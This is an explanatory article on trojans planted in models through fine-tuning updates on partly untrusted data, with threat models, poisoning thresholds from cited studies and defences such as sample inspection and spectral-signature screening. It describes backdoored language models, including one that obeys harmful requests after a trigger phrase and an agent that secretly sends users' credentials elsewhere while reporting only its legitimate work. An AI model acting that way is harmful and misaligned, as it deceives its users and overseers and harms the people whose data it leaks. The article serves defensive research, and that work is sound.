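# Trojans in model updates: fine-tuning a trusted model on partly untrusted data

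## The situation: a trusted model and an update that may not be safe

A trojan in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition chosen by an attacker. Much of the literature calls this a "backdoor". The condition, called the trigger, can be a patch in an image, a phrase in a prompt, a topic or a date. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing tends to miss the trojan. Attackers usually implant a trojan by poisoning the training data, adding examples that pair the trigger with the payload. The model learns this link along with its real task.

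Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, usually in small steps so that the model keeps most of what it has learned. It is much faster than training from scratch. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) cites figures of an hour to fine-tune AlexNet, an early image classifier, and more than six days to train it from scratch. Owners therefore fine-tune their models repeatedly, often on data from people they cannot vouch for.

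### A traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a company runs a classifier that identifies traffic signs in images from a car's camera. Its staff took and labelled the original training photographs. Every few months the company fine-tunes the classifier on pictures that drivers send in, so that it works with snow, new cameras and faded paint. One batch of 10,000 pictures includes 100 from a single contributor that show stop signs with a small yellow sticker and are labelled "speed limit". The poison count is 100 and the poisoning rate is 1%. If the attack works, the updated classifier still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The sticker is the trigger and the misclassification is the payload.

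The attacker wants both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, measured both on almost exactly this case. They trained a detector on 8,612 images of US signs in three categories (stop, speed limit, warning), with 90.0% accuracy. They then trained trojaned versions by pasting a sticker onto copies of the training images and changing the labels. With a yellow square as the trigger, clean accuracy was 89.3%, and the detector labelled 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. With a picture of a flower, the success rate was 93.7% and clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly higher than for the detector without a trojan. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real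 stop sign near their office, and the trojaned detector classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. More recent attacks on sign recognition use less obvious triggers, such as the fluorescent ink in *FIGhost* (2025), which lets the attacker choose when the trigger shows.

Gu and colleagues controlled the whole training run, whereas a driver who sends in photographs does not. But their attack relied mainly on mislabelled pictures in the training set, which a driver can supply.

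Clean accuracy hardly moves because the two lessons barely compete. Li and colleagues write the quantity that training on a poisoned dataset minimises as

L_mix = (1 − α) · L_clean + α · L_poison

Here α is the poisoning rate, L_clean is the average error on honest examples, and L_poison is the average error on triggered examples, scored against the label the attacker wants. At α = 0.01, the honest examples carry 99% of the weight. A large network can usually make both terms small at once because the triggered inputs hardly overlap with the honest ones.

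### The threat model

The defender trained the trusted model, M0, on D0, a dataset it trusts completely. Fine-tuning M0 on the update data, D1, gives the updated model M1, which the defender has to accept or reject. D1 belongs to the same task as D0 (more traffic signs, with the same set of labels), but some of it may be poisoned pairs (T(x), t), where T adds the trigger to an input x and t is the output the attacker wants. The trojan works if M1 is about as accurate on clean inputs as it would have been without the poisoned pairs and outputs t on most inputs of the form T(x). The defender does not know T or t, or whether D1 contains any poisoned pairs.

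Gu and colleagues formalise the usual acceptance check as a threshold, where the user accepts the model if its accuracy on a held-out dataset is at least some value a*. A successful trojan is designed to meet that condition. In software testing, an "oracle" is a way to tell whether a program's output is right. The sign company's labelled photographs give it an oracle for signs, but it has no oracle for whether somebody tampered with M1, because the evidence may appear only under a condition that nobody on its staff would think to try.

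This is the setting of Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*. In their account the defender keeps four things:

- the original data D0;
- a clean test set, held back from training, on which it can run every version of the model;
- the trusted subset, a small part of D1 that it has managed to verify;
- the old model M0.

The defender uses the trusted subset only to test M1, not to repair it. Pasini and colleagues consider such a subset realistic because organisations often have some data that they checked by hand or whose origin they can guarantee. The threat models in *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate trojan defences, also all include a clean held-out dataset, and the defender in *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) has about 1% clean data. For the sign company, 1% of the batch would be 100 verified photographs. A defender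 that runs its own fine-tuning also has the unverified rest of D1, although Pasini and colleagues do not assume the defender can search it.

The attacker controls only some of the examples in D1. Under the standard assumption, as Li and colleagues describe it, the attacker can alter a fraction of the data but does not know the model's architecture, weights or training settings, and cannot interfere with the training run. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the powers they need. Its scheme shows that the attacker needs access twice, first to the training data and later to the inputs of the deployed model, where the trigger has to appear. For traffic signs, the attacker can add the trigger by putting a sticker on a sign. The scheme also treats control over labels as a separate power. If the company's staff label the drivers' pictures themselves, the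 attacker has to use correctly labelled "clean-label" poison, which typically takes more examples. An attacker who can edit the model's weights or the training code falls outside this threat model.

NIST notes that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice, and it lists only a few documented cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter at about the same time, and mislabelled ransomware on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In every case the attackers prepared their samples after the model's release and counted on its owner to keep updating it. The cases are therefore evidence that attackers use the route considered here, but not evidence of trojans, since none of them, as NIST describes them, involved a secret trigger.

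### Where the formulation comes from

Pasini and colleagues call this the "Model Evolution scenario". They treat each fine-tuned model as a new version of a program and adapt regression testing, the software engineering practice of checking that a new version has not broken what worked before. Regression tests normally compare outputs on known cases, but a trojaned M1 gives the right outputs on those cases. They therefore compare the internal activity of the two versions on clean inputs and check whether it has changed more than it would after fine-tuning without a trojan.

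Pasini and colleagues describe the setup as one that the literature had never considered. This may well be right for detection with a trusted predecessor, but earlier work had already described the parts. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a trojan can enter a language system during an update, because users are tempted to install a new version of a model without examining it closely. Li and colleagues defined "time-varying models", a sequence of models in which each one depends on all the data so far and on all the earlier versions. In one of their two cases, the attacker poisons D1, the first update after deployment, as in the Model Evolution scenario. They studied how many later updates such a trojan survives, and argued that time-varying models need their own defences because most existing ones do not carry over directly.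 Pasini and colleagues supply one for use between fine-tuning and release.

### How other trojan problems differ

Most research on trojans starts from a different situation, and results from one situation do not automatically apply to another. The most important factors are what the defender has and whether it includes anything known to be clean that can be compared with the suspect model.

| Situation | What the defender holds | What the attacker controls | Clean reference |
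|---|---|---|---|
| Update of a trusted model | M0, D0, clean test set, trusted subset, the training run | Part of D1 | M0, and clean updates made from D0 |
| Finished model from a stranger | The model, usually a few clean inputs | Everything up to delivery | None, or similar models known to be clean |
| Training outsourced to a server | Its own dataset and training recipe, the returned models | The data and training actually used | Models returned by other servers |
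| Training from scratch on untrusted data | The whole dataset and the training run | Part of the dataset | None |

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community that began work in 2020, studied finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that it did so because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. The programme's teams either searched the weights for statistical anomalies or worked backwards from the model to find a trigger that would set off a trojan. The weight methods did best on smaller models and when a set of reference models was available for comparison.

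An update starts from a trusted model and adds data that may be unsafe. Gu and colleagues tested the reverse case by retraining the final layers of their trojaned US sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The resulting detector scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A Swedish detector built on a clean US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

A client that outsources training knows which data and procedure it asked for, but not what the server did. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) send short stretches of the same training job to several cloud providers and compare the resulting models. Honest servers should return similar models, while a malicious server's model differs because the server has to teach it a second task. When half of the providers were malicious, each with its own trojan, the method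 identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. It assumes that some providers are honest and that the malicious ones do not collude. The method would not help the sign company, because if the poison is already in D1, every honest server will train the same trojan into its copy and the copies will agree.

Training from scratch on untrusted data gives the attacker the same power as in the update problem. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, finds that the attacker can do less and the defender more in this case than when the training platform or the model is untrusted. The defender can clean the data, change the training procedure, or both, but may have nothing it knows to be clean. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), for example, the defender fully controls training but has no clean samples outside the suspect dataset and does not know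 whether that dataset is poisoned.

### What the trusted predecessor adds

The owner of M0 faces the same weak attacker but also starts from a clean model, so in theory this is the best position of the four.

The first benefit of having a trusted model is a narrower search. Someone inspecting a stranger's model has to look for a trojan anywhere in it, but the sign company only has to examine the difference between M0 and M1, because anything the attacker planted arrived with D1. The company can also find out what a normal difference looks like. It can train a model on part of D0, fine-tune it on the rest, and record how much the model changes. Repeating this gives the company a set of clean updates to compare with the real one.

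Whether a planted difference shows up on that measure has to be tested. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a trojaned sign detector that became active only when the sticker was in view. The defender has only clean images, which leave those neurons inactive, so a comparison on clean inputs works only if the poison also changes the rest of the network.

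The advantage also depends on M0 being clean, which many organisations could not confirm. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of the practitioners surveyed said they fine-tune third-party models. A trojan already in such a model is present in both M0 and M1, so comparing the two may show nothing unusual. Even a fully trusted D0 does not rule out every weakness. Reese and colleagues report "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from honest data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit much like planted trojans. These can also pass from M0 to M1 unchanged, in which case a comparison would not reveal them.

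D1 must also resemble D0. If the company uses an update to add a new country's signs, fine-tuning will change the model a good deal even without a trojan, and clean updates made from D0 alone will give too low an estimate of how much change is normal.

### The decision

When M1 is ready, the defender can release it, hold it while M0 stays in service, or reject it. Holding or rejecting M1 is practical because the defender can fall back on M0, but M0 can become less accurate as the data drifts. Li and colleagues simulated gradual drift by rotating handwritten digits a little further in each of 15 rounds, and the accuracy of a model without updates fell from 99% to 46%. On small colour photographs with slowly shifting hues, it fell from 92% to 74%. A defender that blocks every doubtful update will end up running a bad classifier, so false alarms (clean updates that a check flags as trojaned)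 matter as well as missed trojans.

The checks are ordered by when they become possible. Before fine-tuning, the defender can estimate how many poisoned examples an attacker would need and whether anyone could have supplied that many, and can inspect D1 as far as time allows. Once M1 exists, the defender can test its behaviour, including on guessed triggers, and then compare it with M0. If the defender releases M1, it becomes the baseline for the next update, along with any trojan the checks missed.

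## How much poisoned data an update needs, and who can supply it

To plant a trojan through an update, an attacker has to reach the update data and place enough examples in it. The sign company's data is easy to reach because the company accepts labelled photographs from drivers. At other organisations, an outsider may be able to write whole examples, or only the labels, only the inputs or only the ratings.

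### Routes into the update data

Companies that run language models often fine-tune them on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a simulated attacker could use such ratings to make a model favor a false claim, although many people consider the practice low-risk because users can only rate what the model wrote and everyone else's ratings should outweigh one person's. The attacker in the test could type prompts and vote answers up or down, but could not write the training answers. When 200 of the 2,000 items in the set came from the attacker, Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. An attacker who could write training examples directly reached 97%.

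The effect on free-form answers was much weaker. At that scale the model still gave its original answer to open questions about the animal, and in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to induce, and 200 poisoned items were enough to make the model write an unsafe pattern in 60% of open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an ability the model already has is easier than overwriting what it knows. Their laboratory attacks had no trigger, so they were ordinary poisoning.

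Automated collection gives outsiders more freedom, because anyone who can edit a page the collector visits can write a complete example. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. The estimate concerns a language model's initial training, but an update that draws on the same pages has the same weakness.

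Organisations also buy data and labels. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to edit web content. A worker who labels the sign company's own photographs controls only the labels. A partner that hands over an archive controls the images as well, and the archive also contains whatever the partner's own suppliers put there.

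Some updates use no labels. In "model adaptation", the owner of a classifier adjusts it to a new setting by training it on unlabelled images from that setting, often with the model's own predictions in place of labels. An attacker who supplies these images cannot mislabel them, but Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, still planted trojans by supplying such images. On OfficeHome, a collection of images in 65 categories of everyday objects, one of their triggers had an average attack success rate of 80.8% with one adaptation method and 86.9% with another, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. On a different collection, the same trigger's success rates were 45.2% and 50.3%.

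In most of these experiments the attacker supplied the entire dataset, which fits a vendor or partner better than a single driver. Sheng and colleagues also found that attack success rose with the poisoning rate. But they kept the dataset size fixed, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the rate, and the result does not show which of the two mattered.

The real attacks on Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal came through channels like these, and all three were ordinary poisoning rather than trojans. User feedback can also make a model worse without any attacker. Hillel and colleagues mention one such case, OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, or excessive flattery, in GPT-4o, as a known risk of learning from users.

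### Why clean data does not cancel the poison

Suppose the update data holds n clean examples and p poisoned ones. Fine-tuning looks for weights θ that make the average error small:

L(θ) = [Σ_clean ℓ_i(θ) + Σ_poison ℓ_j(θ)] / (n + p)

Here ℓ is the model's error on one example. The formula is the weighted loss from the previous section with the counts written out, since α = p / (n + p). The owner could seemingly protect the model by collecting more clean data, which reduces the poison term's share of the loss. If the sign company enlarges its batch from 10,000 pictures to 100,000 and the number of poisoned pictures stays at 100, that share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

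The share is misleading because a larger dataset also means more training. At each step of fine-tuning the program takes a batch of b examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and moves the weights a short distance the other way. The learning rate η sets the distance. Over one full pass through the data, the total change in the weights is roughly

Δθ ≈ −(η / b) · [Σ_clean ∇ℓ_i + Σ_poison ∇ℓ_j]

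The second sum has p terms for any n. In the larger batch, each step contains a tenth as many poisoned pictures on average, but there are ten times as many steps, so the model still trains on all 100 of them. The formula is approximate because the gradients change as the weights move and many training programs rescale them. It also assumes the company makes a full pass through the data. If the company stopped after 10,000 of the 100,000 pictures, chosen at random, the model would train on about ten poisoned ones.

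Clean examples can offset the poison only if their gradients point the opposite way, and most do not. An ordinary photograph of a speed limit sign, for example, contains no information about what a yellow sticker on a stop sign means. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this explains their own results, because the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction and the clean ones are "largely orthogonal" to it. They did not measure the gradients, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that 100 poisoned items among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose a piece of fake financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% without poison.

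Accuracy on clean inputs barely changes for the same reason. For example, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned to make it comply with harmful requests followed by a certain phrase. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the phrase and refused all of those without it. On a set of easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the trojaned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples 50%. The test had only 100 questions, but a defender choosing between the two fine-tuned models by these scores would have picked the trojaned one.

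Training on examples that contradict the payload, however, can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo that answered in German whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. The sign company could do the same with correctly labelled photographs of stickered stop signs, but only if it already suspected that stickers were the trigger.

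### How many poisoned examples a trojan needs

The German-answer trojan is also the clearest test of whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, which lets customers upload training data without access to the model's weights. They used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs and placed the poisoned examples at random positions. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

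Souly and colleagues ran most settings only once or twice, and at most three times near the threshold. They ran each Llama setting five times and got the same result, again with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed more poisoned data than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

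They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-Turbo results, with n now standing for the size of the whole dataset:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^p)

Solving the formula for p gives about 32 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000, so the attacker needs only about five more examples when the data grows a hundredfold. Both numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 examples observed, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The formula is therefore useful for showing the trend but not for setting a safety limit.

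The pattern also holds when a language model is trained from scratch. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a much higher threshold for a more elaborate trojan. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, as an agent that carries out requests by issuing commands. The trigger was a system date in 2026. When it was present, the agent issued the correct command and an extra one that sent the user's credentials to an outside address, but its reply mentioned only the legitimate work. In the main version of the attack, the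 agent issued the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger.

To find out how much poisoned data it takes to install a trojan, researchers trained 161 models with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a trojan as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that rate, even when they made up nearly half the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations upward.

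Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data. Their data support this less firmly than those of Souly and colleagues, because they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. Trojans also tended to install more often at higher poisoning rates, from 0 of 18 runs below 15% to 4 of 4 above 65%, although the success rate dipped in the middle. Comparing individual runs gives better evidence for their conclusion. Some runs with close to 50% poison failed because they had too few poisoned examples, while two with between 15% and 25% succeeded.

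More clean data helped the attacker by making the trojan harder to notice. With 795 clean conversations, the trojan installed in 11 runs, and in the median of these the payload appeared on 94% of requests without the trigger, which any test would reveal. With 3,181 clean conversations, it installed in 23 runs, and the median rate on such requests was 0.3%. The model apparently needs enough ordinary examples to learn when to leave the payload out, and an update that consists mostly of honest data supplies them.

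Near the threshold, the attack's success depended on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Their attack success rates were 23%, 89% and, in two cases, over 99%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so a defender could not have used training loss to identify the models with a working trojan.

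### Why the thresholds differ

No experiment has isolated why one attack needed fifty examples and another a thousand, but the payloads are one likely reason. GPT-3.5-Turbo could already write German, and Llama could already answer the harmful questions, so the poisoned data only had to link an existing ability to a phrase. The agent had to reproduce a specific command it would not otherwise issue, in the right place and next to the correct command. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. The results of Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that they do, as does the contrast between new facts and insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' work.

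The triggers also differ. Souly and colleagues used an odd three-word phrase that does not appear in normal text. The agent's conversations all included a date, whether clean or poisoned, and it had to learn that 2026, unlike 2025, was the trigger.

Training settings alone can change the number of poisoned examples an attack needs by a large factor. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo to a sixteenth, the number needed to pass 80% success rose from 20 to 90. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps that include poison. Their GPT-3.5-Turbo runs used one example per step, so each poisoned example had its own step. Pallakonda and colleagues used batches of 32 drawn from 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean conversations, so each batch held about eight poisoned ones. The two studies also used different success thresholds, 80%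 and 90% respectively.

The owner of M0 controls the learning rate and can lower it as a partial defence, though this also slows learning from the honest data. The attacker chooses the other factors, so a defender should plan for a trojan that is easy to implant. Twenty examples were enough at the highest learning rate, and fewer might also work. A hundred poisoned examples, the number of stickered photographs in the sign company's batch, would have been enough for the language-switching trojan but far too few for the agent's hidden command.

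Both sets of experiments used language models, so the near-constant number of poisoned examples may not hold for an image classifier. The argument from the loss applies to any network trained this way, but the threshold for traffic signs could be well outside the range of 50 to 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues also assumed that the attacker trains and publishes the model. Their trojan needed only ordinary fine-tuning on a mixed dataset, so someone who placed the same conversations in another party's update should get a similar result. Placing a thousand of them would be harder for a data supplier, however.

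### One-time and continued poisoning

An attacker can contribute poisoned data to a single update (one-time poisoning) or to D1 and the updates that follow (continued poisoning). The difference matters because further training without poisoned data can weaken a trojan. Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of a fine-tuning run for Llama and followed it with clean examples. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how much poison the model had seen. Clean data thus weakened the trojan far more when it came after the poison than when it was mixed in with it. How long a trojan survives in practice depends on the later updates, and an attacker who can contribute to them can restore it.

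An attacker who contributes to several updates may also be able to stay below a limit. Suppose the sign company accepts at most 30 photographs per driver in each update, and the sticker trojan needs 90. If the company fine-tunes only on the newest batch, the model trains on 30 poisoned photographs at a time, and the thousands of clean ones in between can weaken their effect. If it pools old and new batches, as many owners do to keep a model from forgetting, the third update includes all 90. Pooling also makes a one-time attack last, because the poisoned data from D1 is used again in every later update.

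Neither Souly and colleagues nor Pallakonda and colleagues spread poison over separate updates, so the example is an inference. Another experiment by Souly and colleagues gives it some support. They resumed the original training of Pythia, an open language model, and put poison into every batch, every second batch or every fifth. For a given amount of poison per batch, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on and hardly at all on the clean batches in between. But those gaps were only a few steps long, and months of clean data may separate two updates.

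A returning attacker also gets more chances. If a given amount of poison installs the trojan in half of all training runs, and the runs are independent, an attacker who supplies that amount for each of four updates has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of succeeding at least once. A limit on what one contributor can add should therefore cover all the data in a training run as well as the latest batch.

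### An inventory of sources

A defender can estimate its exposure before fine-tuning by listing every source of update data and who can write to it. The estimate depends mainly on how much data one attacker could place in an update, which may be much more than the limit for one account if accounts are free. The size of a source hardly matters, though a large one may be worse if more people can write to it. If nobody knows how much one attacker could place, the defender should record the amount as "unknown" and treat it as above the threshold.

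The entries below are invented for the sign company. An owner of another model would keep the columns and replace the rows.

| Source | Who can write to it | What they control | Most examples one attacker could place in an update | Can they return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' photographs | Anyone with an account | Image and label | 100 per account, with no limit on accounts | Yes, at every update |
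| Drivers' votes on the classifier's answers | Anyone with an account | A vote on the model's answer | 50 per account, with no limit on accounts | Yes, at every update |
| Street scenes collected from the web | Anyone who can post on the sites visited | Image and caption | Unknown | Yes, at every collection |
| Labels from an outside firm | The firm's staff | Label only | 2,000 per worker | Until the contract ends |
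| A partner city's archive | City staff and their suppliers | Image and label | 3,000, the whole archive | No, but the images stay in the pool |
| Unlabelled footage from a new camera | The camera vendor | Image only | The whole set | Yes, with each new model of camera |

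## Inspecting the new data when it cannot all be read

An inventory of sources shows where poison could enter an update, but the defender has to look at the data to find out whether it has. Pasini and colleagues note that a defender may lack the resources, authority or time for a full inspection. The sign company could just about check a whole batch of 10,000 pictures, since one person spending a minute on each would need about 167 hours, or a month of work. With millions of new records, a defender can only read a sample.

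### How large a sample has to be

Suppose the update data holds N examples, k of them poisoned, and a reviewer draws m examples at random. A single draw misses the poison with probability 1 − k/N, and m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^m. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned example is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^m

The formula is exact only if the reviewer puts each example back before drawing the next. Real reviewers do not, so their chances are slightly better. A 95% chance requires m ≈ 3N/k.

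Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough in their from-scratch training runs. If k is 250 and N is 100,000, the poisoning rate is 0.25% and the reviewer has to draw about 1,200 examples. But reviewers may not recognise a poisoned example when they read it. If they recognise only one in ten, the effective k falls to 25 and the sample grows to about 12,000.

| Examples in the update data | Poisoned | Share a reviewer recognises | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours at one minute each |
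|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | All | 300 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 250 | All | 1,200 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 250 | One in ten | 12,000 | 200 |
| 10 million | 250 | All | 120,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 million | 250 | One in ten | 1.2 million | 20,000 |

Two thousand hours is about a working year for one person. The sample has to grow in proportion to the dataset, but the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows, so sampling works worst for the largest updates. Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours, and training them takes time.

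The defender also does not know k and must decide how small an attack is worth catching. Finding one of 50 poisoned examples among 100,000 requires a sample of about 6,000, which takes 100 hours to read. If a reviewer finds no poison in m examples, and would have recognised any that was there, they can rule out only poisoning rates above about 3/m with 95% confidence. A data set of 100,000 could therefore contain 200 poisoned examples even if a reviewer found none in a sample of 1,200.

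Knowing who sent each example can greatly reduce the number a reviewer needs to check. All 100 stickered stop signs in the sign company's batch came from one contributor, so a reviewer who looked at one picture from every contributor would be sure to see a sticker. An attacker can spread the pictures over many accounts or mix them with clean ones, but both take more effort.

People recognise poisoned data mainly when its label is wrong. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked 48 people from three data-labelling companies to pick out suspicious images in 16 sets of 1,000. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 10% of each set was poisoned. The reviewers caught about 92% of the images that had only a wrong label and 89% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label, but they missed more than 86% of the poisoned images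 with correct labels. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%, so the one-in-ten rows of the table are realistic for this kind of poison.

The reviewers also flagged about 9% of the clean images. At that rate, a sample of 1,200 from the 100,000-example update would produce about 110 false flags, with only three poisoned examples expected in the sample, and someone would have to check every flagged image again. Traffic signs may be easier to judge than CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel photographs, but Zeng and colleagues did not test other images.

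### When the defender may not look

A defender with plenty of staff and time may still have no right to read the data, or no way to. In federated learning, for example, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send its owner only the changes to the weights. Many such systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the owner compute the sum of these changes without seeing any one participant's contribution. If the sign company trained its classifier this way in its customers' cars, it would never receive the training photographs.

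In other arrangements, whoever updates the model has the data, but a law or a contract limits who may read it or why. A company that fine-tunes models for business customers may have promised that its staff will not open the uploaded files. A hospital that updates a diagnostic model holds the patients' records, but privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict what it may use them for. Some of these laws also apply to the sign company, because street photographs can show faces and number plates. A supplier's contract may allow the company to train on an archive but not to show it to an outside labelling firm.

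These restrictions often apply to people more strictly than to software. A contract that bars staff from reading the files may still permit an automated check that runs where the data is stored and reports only a score. Secure aggregation prevents even this kind of check unless the participants run it themselves, and one of them may be the attacker.

A defender who is allowed to train on the data but not read it could try to weaken any trojan without finding the poisoned examples. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) add a dummy trojan with a known trigger during fine-tuning, then train the model to ignore that trigger. In their tests on open language models with 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, removing the dummy trojan also substantially weakened the attacker's, apparently because the two relied on similar internal changes. The method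 assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, such as comply with harmful requests, so the sign company would have to guess which signs an attacker wanted to confuse.

### Automated screens

A program can score every example in the update data so that people read only the most suspicious ones. The best-known screens first train a model on the suspect data and then examine how it processes each example. This can work because a model that has learned a trojan processes poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Developers do not have to deploy the model they use for screening.

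**Spectral signatures.** Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced this method for image classifiers. The defender trains a network on all the data and takes one label at a time, such as every picture labelled "speed limit". For each picture x_i it records R(x_i), the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces. It subtracts the average R̄ over all pictures with that label and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each picture then gets the score

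τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring pictures and trains a new network on the rest. The idea is that the network can only use the sticker to classify the poisoned pictures as speed limits, so it represents the sticker strongly, and these pictures all lie far from the average in the same direction.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per label. With 250 poisoned images, the network assigned about 90% of triggered test images to the attacker's label. After screening and retraining, that share was often within one percentage point of the share for a network trained without poisoned images. The same calculation on the raw pixels failed because ordinary differences between photographs obscured the trigger.

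Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates poisoned from honest examples when the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label. The squared distance must be at least 120σ² when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and 2,400σ² when 0.25% are. The method can still work at smaller distances, but the guarantee requires the most separation for small attacks, which are also the hardest to find by sampling.

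The defender also needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, because the original method removes one and a half times that number from every label. With ten labels and a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of which are clean. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes a version that instead flags examples scoring well above the average, so the defender chooses a threshold rather than a limit. Researchers have also used the method on models that process program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that the attacks tested on such models succeeded every time, even at a 1% poisoning rate.

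**Activation clustering**, also from 2018, starts from the same late-layer numbers but sorts each label's examples into two groups by similarity. If one group is unusually small or clearly separate, the defender inspects it. The defender assumes that honest examples of a label form a single group, but pictures of speed limit signs taken by day and by night could form two. A few dozen poisoned pictures among thousands may also be too few to form their own group, in which case the method splits the honest pictures and leaves the poisoned ones among them.

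**Separation by training loss.** A network usually learns a trigger sooner than it learns to recognise real objects, because the trigger looks much the same every time. Early in training, its loss (a measure of error) tends to be lower on poisoned examples than on clean ones. However, some clean examples are just as easy to learn, so removing everything below a fixed loss either discards too many of them or leaves some poisoned examples in.

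Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, address this with HARVEY, a method that deliberately trains a model to specialise in the trojan:

1. Train a network briefly on all the data and treat the half with the lowest loss as suspects.
2. Train a new network on the suspects, and also train it to get the remaining examples wrong. Score the whole dataset with this network, select a smaller and more heavily poisoned set of suspects, and repeat for 20 rounds.
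3. Use the network from the first round, which still recognises some real objects, to pick out honest examples among the final suspects.
4. Train the model that will go into service on everything except the remaining suspects.

The loss in the scoring step amounts to treating an example as suspect if the specialised network gives its label a probability above one half. By the end, that network has learned little besides the trojan, so it gives a high probability mainly to the labels of poisoned examples and of clean examples that have the attacker's target label.

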